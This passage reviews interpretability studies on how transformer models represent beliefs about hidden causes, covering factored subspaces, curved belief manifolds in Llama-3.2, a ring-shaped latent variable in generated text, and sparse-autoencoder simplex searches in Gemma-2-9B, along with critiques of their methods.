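Later experiments have several hidden causes. Five independent causes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a belief over all of them needs 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs, one for each cause, need only two dimensions each, or ten in total. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested this with three such causes and two others that also need two dimensions each. After training, 11 directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, whereas a joint belief was predicted to need 135. The causes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, so clustering each subspace separately would be more informative than looking for 243 clusters in the full space.

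Pretrained models can also represent beliefs as continuous curves. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 long lists of random numbers drawn from normal distributions. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the hidden states followed a smooth curve. Linear classifiers could distinguish nine means with up to 99 per cent accuracy, but there were nine groups because the experimenters chose nine values.

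The average of states on such a curve can lie off the curve. Moving a state halfway along the straight line from the centre for 300 to the centre for 700 took it off the curve, and the model predicted numbers with too wide a spread. Moving it along the curve instead kept the spread closer to the correct one. A k-means centre that averages a long stretch of a curve could have the same problem, which would make the centre-replacement test fail even if the states carried a simple variable.

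*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used more realistic text with a known hidden cause. One language model wrote the text while a hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, steered its word choices. At each token, the variable had a 5 per cent chance of moving to a neighbouring state. A second model, with 110 million parameters, learned from the text alone. A linear readout of its hidden states identified the current state 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer that knew the whole process.

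The average hidden states for the eight values formed a ring in the first two principal components. This was partly an artefact, because hidden states just after a switch still carry information about the previous value, which pulls neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from these two components. A search of other directions found a ring that explained 38 per cent of the variance between the averages. A random order would explain 2/7, or 29 per cent, on average, so the ring is modest, but the true order fitted best of all 2,520 possible orders. The variable added little information per token, so k-means on the full states would probably have grouped them by ordinary features of language rather than by the variable's value.

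Finding such structures is harder when the hidden cause is unknown. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) grouped the autoencoder features of Gemma-2-9B and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a higher-dimensional simplex. Levinson chose the number of corners from an elbow in the fitting error. For five of the 13 candidate groups, position in the simplex predicted the next token better than any single feature did in at least one of two tests. This was not true for any of the three groups made from randomly chosen features.

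The comparison with random groups is slightly uneven because two of them contained 47 and 51 features, while the real groups had at most 26. The best single feature is more likely to predict well when there are more features to choose from. Steering separated the real and random groups less well, and only one real group scored above the best random one. That group seemed to represent grammatical person. Near the corners of the simplex, position predicted better than any single feature, but it did not in the interior, where a mixed belief should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.
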